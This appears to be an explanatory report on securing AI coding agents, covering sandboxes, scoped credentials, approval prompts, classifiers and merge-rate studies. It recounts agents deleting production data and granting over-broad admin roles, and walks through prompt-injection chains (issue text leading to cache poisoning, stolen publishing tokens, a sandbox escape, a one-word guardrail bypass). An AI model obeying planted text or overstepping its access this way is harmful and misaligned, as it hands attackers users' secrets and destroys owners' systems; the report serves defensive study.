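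As with Codex, the boundary doesn't always surround the whole agent. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, while its file-editing tools and connections to outside services still run directly on the machine. A container or virtual machine can enclose everything, but the agent can still change any project files it has permission to write and, if it has network access, leak any data it has permission to read.

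Network limits can make a stolen or forgotten key useless. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume by sending a request to Railway's address, so a rule blocking that address would have stopped it even though its token allowed the deletion. But if the task includes checking a deployment on Railway, the team has to allow the address, and a rule based only on addresses would then let through deletion requests as well as status checks.

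Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring network or host access breaks the isolation. A sandbox would not have helped much in the Kiro case, because the engineers had asked Kiro to change the environment it deleted.

### Credentials made for the task

When an agent has to reach a live system, its credentials determine what it can do there. A narrow, short-lived credential might let the lockout agent read the test database and upload to one branch, then expire after two hours. An agent that finds a token valid for a year can use it long after everyone has forgotten what it was for, as probably happened at PocketOS. Railway now offers a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens, stores none on disk, and asks the user which projects to include.

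An agent can still misuse a credential during its task even if the credential expires after two hours, since a deletion can take nine seconds. The credential must therefore also be limited to the permissions the task requires.

Giving the agent its own account makes narrow permissions easier to set. If the agent uses the developer's account, removing its access to production removes the developer's too. With separate accounts, the agent can have fewer permissions than the developer, the team can tell from the logs which of the two issued a command, and it can shut the agent out without stopping the developer's work. Separate accounts don't solve the approval problem from the previous section, so the team still has to prevent developers from being the only ones to approve their agents' changes.

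Agents may also create credentials for others. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to grant a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. An automatic check blocked the action. A team could prevent this with a rule that an agent cannot grant permissions it does not have, though the rule helps only if the agent's own permissions are narrow.

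### Approval prompts

Many agents ask the user for approval before they run a command. This is in principle a flexible form of least privilege, because the user grants each permission when the agent needs it, but users approve nearly every request. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

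A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in a thousand were dangerous. Anthropic therefore had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study was measuring. During each session, the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the earlier evidence on fatigue and rare targets.

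Anthropic also gave the dangerous commands to an automatic classifier, a model that decides whether to block each action. The published totals imply the following split:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier blocked 89.0% of the commands. Adding the testers' decisions would have raised this to only 89.6%, so a person who has already clicked through dozens of prompts adds almost nothing as a second check.

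The testers were not working on their own projects and risked nothing, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing prompts with its classifier. But even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss more than half.

Users also turn off permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which permits almost anything, including deleting files and sending data. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

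### Classifiers in place of prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, which uses the classifier, the default for many Claude Code users. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check, as do edits inside the project folder, which the team can inspect later. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands. A fast first pass blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second pass rechecks those cases to reduce false alarms. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

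The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It also doesn't receive command output. This protects it from instructions planted there, but it may not be able to determine where the agent got the name of a resource the agent is trying to delete.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, the second pass cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions, but raised the share of real overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic had only 52 such actions to test on, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history.

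Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Harm as severe as deleting production data, which the user had not explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

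In the earlier formula, a classifier lowers h, the share of actions that do harm, but not L, the size of the loss. If an agent has a password to the live database and the classifier misses one deletion, the team can still lose the whole database. Narrow permissions and a classifier therefore work best together. Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to important production systems.

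### Why nobody knows what a task will need

Least privilege requires someone to know what access a task needs before it begins. For example, adding a lockout after repeated wrong passwords seems to need only the login code and a test database. But the agent may discover during the work that it needs permissions nobody planned for, because the database has nowhere to store the count of wrong passwords, the test server runs an old version, or the message to locked-out customers comes from another repository.

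Suppose a task needs ten permissions and the team has an independent 95% chance of foreseeing each one. The chance of foreseeing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of such tasks would stop partway for lack of a permission. A person who lacked access would ask a colleague and work on something else in the meantime. A developer running several agents would get such requests all day, and could end them by issuing one token with access to everything.

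Permission systems also can't express some limits. A computing cluster can let an account cancel jobs, but if several people run jobs under that account, the permission can't be limited to the one the user means by "my job". Similarly, "old branches" might mean the developer's own copies or those the whole team shares. A narrower permission helps only if the system records the distinction the user has in mind.

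Teams can give an agent few permissions at first and let it request more as it learns what the task involves. They could also have the agent ask for approval of a whole plan, including the access it needs, instead of single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of permission prompts, so they evidently read plans more closely. However, they probably reject many of those plans because of the design rather than the risks, and a plan approved at the start can't list permissions for problems the agent hasn't found yet.

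## Prompt injection through the development pipeline

Prompt injection lets a stranger set an agent's task by hiding an instruction in an issue, a comment or a package that the agent reads, whereas the agents that deleted live databases were trying to finish tasks their own users had set. The closest human equivalent is phishing, but a phishing email has to fool a person, who may become suspicious and warn colleagues. Anthropic notes that an attacker could send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it.

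### From a stranger's text to a leaked password

Suppose the team with the login page keeps its code in a public repository, where anyone can report a bug by opening an issue. Each new issue starts an agent that labels it as a bug, a question or a request. A stranger opens an issue that looks like a complaint about the account lockout but also contains instructions for the agent. If the agent follows them, it can carry them out with any tool or credential the job gives it. It might post a password in a public comment, or change a file that another job will use.

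Code review and branch protection may never be triggered, because they apply to proposed changes to the shared code and nobody proposes one here. The labelling job runs within minutes of the issue's arrival, on servers that few people watch. If the attacker obtains the credential for publishing releases, they can upload a malicious version directly to a registry such as npm without changing the main branch. A reviewer who read the whole repository would find nothing wrong, much as in the xz attack. Of the older safeguards, only least privilege directly limits what the attacker can do.

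### How a labelling job led to the release keys

Cline is a coding agent that developers can install from npm. Its maintainers used another agent, Claude Code, to sort incoming issues. Any user could start Claude Code by opening an issue, and it had permission to run commands. The researcher Adnan Khan found that text in an issue's title could lead it to run an attacker's code.

Willison (2026), in *6th March 2026*, explains why this was more dangerous than it looked. The sorting job had no access to the secrets for publishing new versions, but it shared a cache of reusable downloaded libraries with the nightly release job, which did. An attacker who controlled the sorting job could replace the cached libraries with malicious ones. The release job would then load them and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing secrets.

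According to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Cline ignored Khan's last private warning on February 7, 2026. Khan published the findings two days later, and the maintainers merged a fix about 30 minutes after that. On February 17, somebody published a malicious version of Cline, which stayed up for about eight hours before the maintainers withdrew it. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package* (2026) attributes the release to a compromised publishing token. The altered package only installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, but it could have done far worse. Cline had deleted the vulnerable jobs, but the stolen token still worked eight days later. Besides fixing such a flaw, a team needs to replace every secret an attacker could have reached through it.

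*Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) reports a similar weakness in OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex. OpenAI used Codex to label issues in Codex's public repository. The researchers used an injected instruction to run code in the agent's sandbox, escaped it, and then poisoned a cache. This gave them control over what OpenAI would publish as its official npm package, which developers download millions of times a month.

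The researchers published their findings in November 2026 with OpenAI's agreement and described no malicious release. They work for Depi, which sells software for finding such attack paths. Customers had seen the company's warning about Codex and assumed it was a false alarm. Worty and Madder had worked together for only six months, so the weakness apparently still existed well after the attack on Cline.

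### Leaks through read access

An attacker may not need to change any code to inject a prompt. In July 2026, the security company Noma disclosed GitLost, an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs AI agents inside GitHub's automation. Text in a public issue made an agent copy private data into a public comment. The attacker needed no access to the organisation's private repositories. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reports no confirmed use of the attack outside the research.

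*Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub* (Cross, 2026) reports that GitHub's guardrails made the agent refuse at first, but adding a single word to the request bypassed them. The vulnerable workflow could read every repository in the organisation, public or private. If its token had been limited to the repository where the issue appeared, the agent would have had no private code to copy.

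### Attacks through packages and project files

Malicious instructions can also reach an agent through software that a developer installs. In July 2025, an outsider modified the public code of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, to instruct an AI agent to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a token in the build configuration had excessive permissions, which let the attacker commit the code.

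Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the malicious commit to July 13 and its release to July 17. Amazon discovered it only on July 23, after a warning from outside researchers. It then replaced the credentials, removed the code and released a clean version. The malicious code had passed every safeguard before the release and reached users, but luckily a syntax error kept it from running. McLaughlin's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* reports that, according to AWS, no customers lost data.

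The attack on Nx, a popular tool for building software, did more damage. On August 21, 2025, its maintainers added a job that handled pull request titles unsafely. BeyondMachines reports that attackers used a crafted title to steal the npm publishing token and then released eight malicious versions. Kurmi (2025) reports in *s1ngularity* that these were available for just over five hours from August 26. When a developer installed one, a script used AI coding tools already on the machine to help search for secrets.

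Researchers at the security company Wiz counted more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 files among the leaked data. *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), a less reliable source, gives later totals of 2,180 compromised accounts and 7,200 exposed repositories. Nx removed the packages, revoked the token and adopted a safer publishing method, according to a summary of Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*. But many victims had not replaced their own stolen tokens. Three weeks later, attackers used some of these tokens to spread a worm called Shai-Hulud through more npm projects, according to Datadog Security Labs.

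The first break-in at Nx exploited an older weakness called shell injection and did not depend on an AI model. An automated job inserted the pull request's title into a command, so the computer ran part of the title as code. This weakness is still common enough to attract attackers. On September 1, 2026, somebody tried to exploit it in 61 public repositories through at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments, most of them posted within 43 minutes. Owen (2026) reports in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* that researchers found signs that the commands had run in two cases but could not tell whether any code had changed.

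A project's own files can carry an attack too. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports that Mozilla's 0DIN security programme showed that a repository that looks clean could expose Claude Code to injection and give an attacker remote control of the machine. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes a real-world worm, Miasma, that planted itself in seven kinds of configuration file, including ones for Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor. Some of these files run commands as soon as a developer opens the folder. In June 2026, Amazon fixed a flaw of this kind affecting its Q plugins. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) notes that the attack worked only if the user agreed to trust the project, which people often do with a project they have just chosen to download.

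Agents also load plugins. A marketplace may review one version of a plugin and tell agents to use only that version. In September 2026, the company AIR Security disclosed that this restriction did not work in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot or Gemini CLI. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the flaw of the same name let a plugin's owner swap in malicious code without the user clicking anything. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that the agents requested the reviewed version but never checked that they had received it. Unlike prompt injection, this flaw has a straightforward remedy, which is to make the agent check the version it receives.

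### What each defence gives up

A team can interrupt the path from outside text to harm at several points, but each defence leaves some attacks possible and makes the agent less useful:

| Defence | What an attacker may still do | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No secrets in jobs that read outside text | Reach another job's secrets through a shared cache | Tasks that need a live service |
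| A read-only token | Leak anything the token can read | Automatic labels, replies and fixes |
| Human approval before a job starts | Hide text from the person approving | Fast responses and some staff time |
| Separating reading from acting | Cause a wrong but permitted result | Tasks with open-ended results |
| Training and filters | Keep trying new wording | Computing time and probably some false alarms |

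Removing every secret is hard because even a labelling job usually needs a key to pay for the model. The team can give that key a spending limit and keep more valuable secrets elsewhere. The team also has to stop jobs that read outside text from writing to any cache that a release job loads. The release job then takes longer because it has to download its own libraries.

Human approval requires someone to look at a stranger's issue or pull request before any agent does. This suits a project that gets five issues a day better than one that gets five hundred. The approver also may not see everything the agent will read. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges that invisible characters could hide malicious commands from a user, and that both products could run some commands without the user's confirmation. Approvers who see hundreds of harmless issues are likely to become less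 careful, as people did with permission prompts.

Separating reading from acting works well when the reading agent only has to return a simple result. For the login team, one agent could read each issue with no tools and return either "bug", "question" or "request". An ordinary program would check that the word is on the list and apply the label. A malicious issue could then get the wrong label but could not expose a password. If the team also wants an agent to fix the bug, that agent needs to know what the stranger reported. A summary from the first agent could repeat the malicious instruction, so the second agent would still need narrow permissions, and its code would need review.

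npm's trusted publishing, which Nx adopted, protects the last step. The registry accepts releases from a named job and gives it a short-lived credential, so there is no long-lived token to steal. If Cline had used only this method, a token stolen earlier would have been useless on February 17. Trusted publishing would not stop an attacker whose code already runs inside the release job, and a poisoned cache can put it there.

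### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports prompt injection success rates that vary widely with the attacker's effort. Some of the lower rates come from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with UK and US government AI institutes, using 1,804 attacks from public competitions that had worked on several models. Claude Fable 5.1 followed the injected instruction in 0.1% of single attempts, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of at least one success. That chance was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5, 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash (the lowest among other companies' models), and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest.

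Even 0.1% matters when attacks are cheap. If an attacker sends the same text to 1,000 repositories and each has an independent 0.1% chance of falling for it, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%.

A fixed set of attacks also shows little about an attacker who learns from failure. Gray Swan therefore trained an attacking program, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios and tested it on the same ones, with 200 attempts at each. The results for a newer, stronger version of Shade are much worse, even with a filter that inspects what an agent's tools return before the model acts on it:

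| Model, with extended thinking | Attempts that succeeded, no filter | Attempts that succeeded, with filter | Scenarios broken at least once, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

Opus 5 without the filter failed in only 2.7% of attempts against the older version of Shade. Training Shade for longer on more varied attacks raised that rate to 90.9%, although Opus 5 had not changed. A low failure rate may therefore mean only that nobody has yet built a strong enough attacker.

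Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact setup and could be detected if they try repeatedly. These obstacles are weaker for public repositories, whose automation files are often public too. An attacker could copy the setup and practise privately before opening an issue.

The results for Fable 5.1 are also hard to interpret. A safety system passed about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because they looked related to hacking. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, and all the successful attacks were on Opus 4.8. This is encouraging, but the attacks in the requests Fable 5.1 kept may have been milder. Users are exposed to both models, so the combined success rate is the relevant one.

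Attack success rates can also vary widely between setups, so a team can't assume that the average applies to its own. With the filter on, the older Shade succeeded in 2.05% of its attempts against Fable 5.1. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 200 attempts at each scenario would have broken about 98% of them. Shade broke only 18 of the 40, which means that some setups were much easier to attack than others.

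Anthropic's strongest protection combines the filter with the classifier that checks an agent's actions in auto mode. In a test of browser agents across 110 scenarios, no attack got past this combination when the agent ran on Fable 5.1. However, professional attackers had developed those attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic did not report how the combination performed in the coding scenarios.

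### Solving injection or containing it

Specialists disagree about whether better models can solve prompt injection or whether teams can only limit the harm. The case for better models is that they are improving quickly. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. If the trend continues, successful injections might become rare enough for teams to treat them like other residual risks.

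The case for containment rests on prompt injection being harder to eliminate than shell injection. A programmer can fix the flaw in the Nx job by passing the title to the command as data, so that the computer never runs it. A language model does not separate data from instructions in this way, so the National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection can be fixed completely. Training makes a model less likely to follow planted text, but attackers search for cases where it still does. Trent recommends treating an agent as untrusted code that an adversary can steer.

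Containment can fail too. Worty and Madder escaped a sandbox, and Cline's separation of secrets had a gap its maintainers had overlooked. But a team can find and close such a gap, while it can't list every sentence that might mislead a model. Limits on access also keep working when somebody invents a better attack. For jobs that can reach release credentials or private code, the measured rates are far too high to rely on the model alone. Relying on the model is safer for a labelling agent that can only choose among three words, because even a successful attack would do little harm.

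## What became of agent-written pull requests in public repositories

Any one safeguard can fail, but a change to a public project usually has to pass several in a row. GitHub records much of this process, including who opened a pull request, which checks failed, who commented and whether anyone merged it. Researchers have used these records to compare agents' changes with people's. The records are fairly good evidence of which changes projects accepted, but much weaker evidence of whether those decisions were right.

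### How researchers find agents' pull requests

Most of the studies draw on AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by five agents: Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. It contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 public repositories, with a cut-off of August 1, 2025 (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026, *AIDev*). It also includes comments, reviews, code changes and a timeline of events for a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests. These come from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users use to bookmark projects they like.

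*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) lists the searches used to find agent-written pull requests for the dataset, which rely on traces the agents leave. Codex, Copilot and Cursor put their work on branches whose names begin with the product's name, Devin has its own account, and Claude Code adds a line that names Claude as a co-author. If a developer renames the branch or deletes the line, the pull request drops out of the agent group and may end up in a human comparison group. Code that someone copied from a chatbot can also end up there. The human groups therefore contain an unknown amount of AI-written code, which probably makes agents and people look more alike than they are.

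The curated pull requests are also old by the standards of coding agents, dating from December 2024 to July 2025. About 65% came from Codex, which OpenAI released in May 2025, and just 459 came from Claude Code. An average over all the agents therefore mostly reflects Codex's first months. Popular projects may also have more reviewers and better tests than most, so the results may not apply to small or private ones.

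### How many pull requests projects merged

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) made one of the more careful comparisons, using separately collected data. It matched 567 pull requests that developers created with Claude Code between February and April 2025 with 567 that the same developers wrote without it for the same projects. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Similar shares of the merged pull requests needed no further commits (54.9% with Claude Code and 58.5% without), and the median time to merge was a little over an hour for both.

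The matching removes differences between developers, but not between their tasks. The Claude Code pull requests added a median of 48 lines, against 24 for the others, and 40% had more than one purpose, compared with 12%. Larger, mixed changes are harder to accept whoever writes them. These developers had also written other changes for the same projects, so the 83.8% is weak evidence of how a project would treat agent-written pull requests from a developer it didn't know.

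Merge rates for the five agents in AIDev differ widely, and they also depend on how researchers count:

| Author | Merged, as a share of all pull requests | Merged, as a share of those merged or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 74.6% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 71.3% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 55.5% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 55.0% |
| People | not reported | 82.6% |

The first column comes from *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026). The second comes from *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026), which excludes pull requests that were still open. Excluding them makes sense because the last recorded outcome in the dataset came only a few hours after the last pull request, so many projects hadn't decided yet. Excluding them raises Copilot's acceptance rate by 12 percentage points, and by this count projects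 accepted Codex's work slightly more often than people's.

Ehsani and colleagues report a merge rate of 71.5% across all the agents, but without Codex it would be 50.9%. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026) recommends against reporting pooled rates without a breakdown by agent.

Developers also choose which tasks to give an agent, and this can change its merge rate even if the quality of its work stays the same. According to Ehsani and colleagues, projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes but only 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their performance improvements. An agent with these merge rates would have 74% of its pull requests merged if half were documentation and half bug fixes, but only 66% if a tenth were documentation and the rest bug fixes. In the first version of AIDev, documentation accounted for 21% of Codex's pull requests and 8% of those written by people, so easier work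 explains part of Codex's high merge rate. It can't explain all of it, because Codex also had the highest merge rate for bug fixes.

The receiving project matters too. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, measured how much of the variation in waiting times lies between repositories. The measure is

ICC = τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where τ² is the variance between repositories' typical waiting times and σ² is the variance among pull requests in the same repository. Suppose one project deals with three pull requests after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and another after 20, 40 and 80. Most of the variation lies between the two projects, so the ICC is high. For agents' pull requests, Russo estimated 0.39 after adjusting for the agent, the size of the change and visible features of the project.

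Projects also differed more in how they handled agents' pull requests than people's. In 280 repositories that received both, the variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents' pull requests. Merge and waiting times therefore partly reflect each project's habits, and an agent that did well in one project may do badly in another even if its code is no worse.

### Why a merge rate can't show that the safeguards work

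A merge rate measures what reviewers let through. Let g be the share of submitted changes that are sound, a the share of sound changes that reviewers merge, and b the share of faulty changes that they merge. The merge rate is

M = ga + (1 − g)b.

Two projects can have the same merge rate even if only one of them reviews changes carefully:

| | Careful project | Careless project |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted changes that are sound (g) | 80% | 80% |
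| Sound changes merged (a) | 95% | 80% |
| Faulty changes merged (b) | 20% | 80% |
| Merge rate (M) | 80% | 80% |
| Share of merged changes that are faulty | 5% | 20% |

The careless project's decisions are no better than chance, yet its merge rate looks as good as the other project's. Researchers would need to know a and b to tell the two projects apart, and the public record contains neither.

Public records give some signs of how closely people reviewed agents' pull requests. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 364 merged agent pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars. In 79.1% of them, no reviewer had asked for a revision or added a correction before the merge. For Codex, this was true of 165 of 167. Russo found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests took no more than six minutes to merge. In repositories that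 received pull requests from both agents and people, 9.6% of agents' pull requests and 2.9% of people's were merged within two minutes, with no recorded review or comment.

A six-minute merge isn't necessarily careless, since a developer may have watched the agent work and read the code before the pull request was opened. In the first version of AIDev, 75.3% of people's pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 58.2% of agents'. Many public projects had never strictly required review before merging.

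*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) examined 25,264 pull requests by Codex, Copilot and Claude Code from May to July 2025. A single person oversaw the agent in nearly nine out of ten, and in 19,488 that person both reviewed the change and added commits. The second figure probably overstates how much reviewing took place. Russo reports that only 24.2% of the curated pull requests received a formal review, so many of Raida's reviewers may have done little more than merge or close the change.

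Projects merged 81.2% of agent-written pull requests overseen by one person and 80.3% of those overseen by several, Raida told Help Net Security in *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). But single overseers mostly handled new features and groups mostly handled fixes, so the similar rates don't show that the additional people were useless.

*Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found that agents authorised fewer than 0.1% of merges, even where they opened at least 96% of the pull requests. GitHub's records can't confirm whether a person was using the account that authorised the other merges, so this finding doesn't establish that people made those decisions. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) found no human intervention during the work in 58% of 7,581 Copilot pull requests, and typically only two rounds of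 it in the others.

Projects merge agent pull requests more often when people are more involved in them. In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, projects merged 82.0% of agent pull requests that listed a person as both author and committer of the code, and 64.3% of those with a bot as author and a person as committer. Human oversight may improve the code, or developers may put effort only into changes they already think are worth saving. The study concludes that only a randomised experiment could separate the two explanations.

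### Why projects turned agents down

If the safeguards were catching bad code, the rejected pull requests should contain evidence of it. Ehsani and colleagues looked for the main reason behind 600 rejections, of which 562 were still accessible:

| Main reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No meaningful response from any person | 228 |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 |
| Failed automated tests or builds | 99 |
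| Incorrect or incomplete code | 34 |
| Unwanted feature | 24 |
| Other, such as the wrong branch or a licensing concern | 35 |

Automated checks caught about three times as many faulty changes as people visibly did. The checks also seem to influence merge decisions, since each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge. People may have found more faults than the table shows, because a reviewer who sees a failing test doesn't need to look for another reason to reject the change, and some who closed a pull request without comment may have read it first.

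Maintainers often reject pull requests without explanation, which is a problem for all of this research. Nakashima and colleagues studied 654 rejections and found no explanation for 67.9%. The share was similar for agents' pull requests (69.0%) and people's (62.4%), so maintainers were not singling out agents. Watanabe and colleagues found no explanation for 63.7% of the rejected Claude Code pull requests.

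Many of the known reasons for rejection are unrelated to quality. Peralta and colleagues found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of 353 rejections. Another 31.2% resulted from how the project worked, such as when somebody had already solved the problem or had opened the pull request only as a test. Nakashima and colleagues attributed 32.1% of Devin's rejections in their sample to inactivity, which is consistent with Devin's feature for closing its own stale pull requests. One developer closed a Copilot pull request, explaining that it was "just an experiment".

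Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, spent about 100 hours examining 326 unmerged bug fixes and sorted the reasons they failed into twelve categories. With so many possible reasons, a rejection rate is about as hard to interpret as a merge rate. A project that closes half of its agents' pull requests without merging them may have strict reviewers, or it may have developers who start three agents on the same bug and keep the best result.

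Projects seem more cautious where mistakes could be dangerous. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identified 1,293 security-related agent pull requests, about 4% of the curated set. Projects merged these less often than other agent pull requests and took longer to decide. Most of the work was supportive, such as adding tests, improving error handling or tightening a configuration. Fixes for known flaws were less common.

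Siddiq and colleagues found that rejection was more closely linked to complexity and wordy text than to explicit security topics, so the extra caution may not have been a response to the security risk itself. Reviewers who react to length could approve a short change with a serious flaw, such as an unlock page that lacks a permission check.

### What happened after the merge

Reverts come closer than merge rates to measuring escaped defects, because a revert means someone decided that a merged change should not have gone in. Kraishan followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days each. The human-written ones came from repositories that had also received agent-written pull requests during the same period.

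| Author | Merged pull requests followed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance could easily explain. Kraishan concludes that which agent wrote a change matters more than whether an agent wrote it. The result is also evidence against the idea that projects were accepting a lot of agent-written code that they soon had to remove.

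Kraishan's method of counting reverts is crude, however. He took the file each pull request had changed most and counted the pull request as reverted if the message of any later commit to that file mentioned a revert. A pull request can therefore count as reverted when the project actually undid someone else's later edit, so frequently edited files will have high revert rates whoever writes the code. The Codex pull requests came from all 2,807 repositories, whereas the human ones came from the 810 that had both kinds, so some of Codex's advantage may reflect less active projects.

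Even a perfect count of reverts would miss most escaped defects. Suppose 10% of merged changes are faulty, people notice half of these faults within 90 days, and they undo the change in a third of those cases and repair it in the rest. The revert rate is

0.10 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1.7%.

If busy maintainers notice only a quarter of the faults, the revert rate halves to 0.8%, although the code is just as bad. A falling revert rate can therefore mean that the code has improved or that fewer people are checking it. Codex had the lowest revert rate but also the fewest review records, which covered 5.4% of its pull requests, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's. Some reverts have nothing to do with defects, such as when a team postpones a feature.

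Repairs are harder to trace than reverts, and agents do some of them. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that in follow-up fixes opened by an agent, agents wrote 87.4% of the commits on average. An agent may therefore introduce a fault that it or another agent later fixes without a revert, so the fault never shows up in the revert rate.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) avoids part of this problem by counting changes that introduced bugs, whether or not anyone reverted them. It compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones from popular Python projects, using data up to November 2025. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or slightly less likely, and most of the differences were too small to be reliable. The method still misses bugs that nobody has noticed. Developers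 may also have given the agents easier tasks, since the study found that agents mostly did repetitive, well-structured work.

Kraishan's comparison of security smells, described earlier, is consistent with this. The odds that an agent's pull request contained a smell (the chance that it did divided by the chance that it didn't) were 0.63 times the odds for a person's. Agents did better mainly on passwords written into the code and on commands that execute arbitrary text. Claude Code was an exception, and the share of its pull requests with smells was about twice that of people's. However, its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people's, so a scanner had far more code to check.

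These results are fairly good news about the average merged change from mid-2025, but they don't show that the safeguards were adequate, because that depends on the total number of bad changes merged. If a team replaces 100 human merges with 300 by an agent, and the revert rate falls from 11.5% to 6.1%, as in Kraishan's figures for Codex, reverts still rise from about 12 to 18.

### When strangers send agents

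Anyone can open a pull request in most public projects, and the maintainers, often volunteers, have to decide what to do with it. Writing the change used to take far longer than reading it, and that effort acted as a filter that nobody had to maintain. Someone who spent a weekend fixing a bug probably used the software, had at least run the code and would answer questions about it.

An agent removes most of that effort. In the first version of AIDev, Li and colleagues found a developer who submitted 164 pull requests in three days with an agent, after submitting 176 in the previous three years without one. Copilot finished half of its pull requests within 13 minutes. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which developers worried about the growing gap between the effort it takes to produce a contribution and the effort it takes to review it.

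This can hurt a project even if it receives more good code than before. Suppose a maintainer has five hours a week and needs half an hour for each pull request. In the past, ten arrived each week, and the maintainer read them all and merged the six that were worth merging. With agents, 50 arrive and 15 are worth merging. The maintainer can still read only ten, and if they pick these at random, they will find and merge about three good ones, half as many as before, even though the project now receives more than twice as many.

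Maintainers are likely to review pull requests from contributors they recognise first, which protects the project but leaves newcomers waiting. The 228 rejected pull requests that nobody answered might be an early sign of this, although some came from developers who had lost interest in their own experiments.

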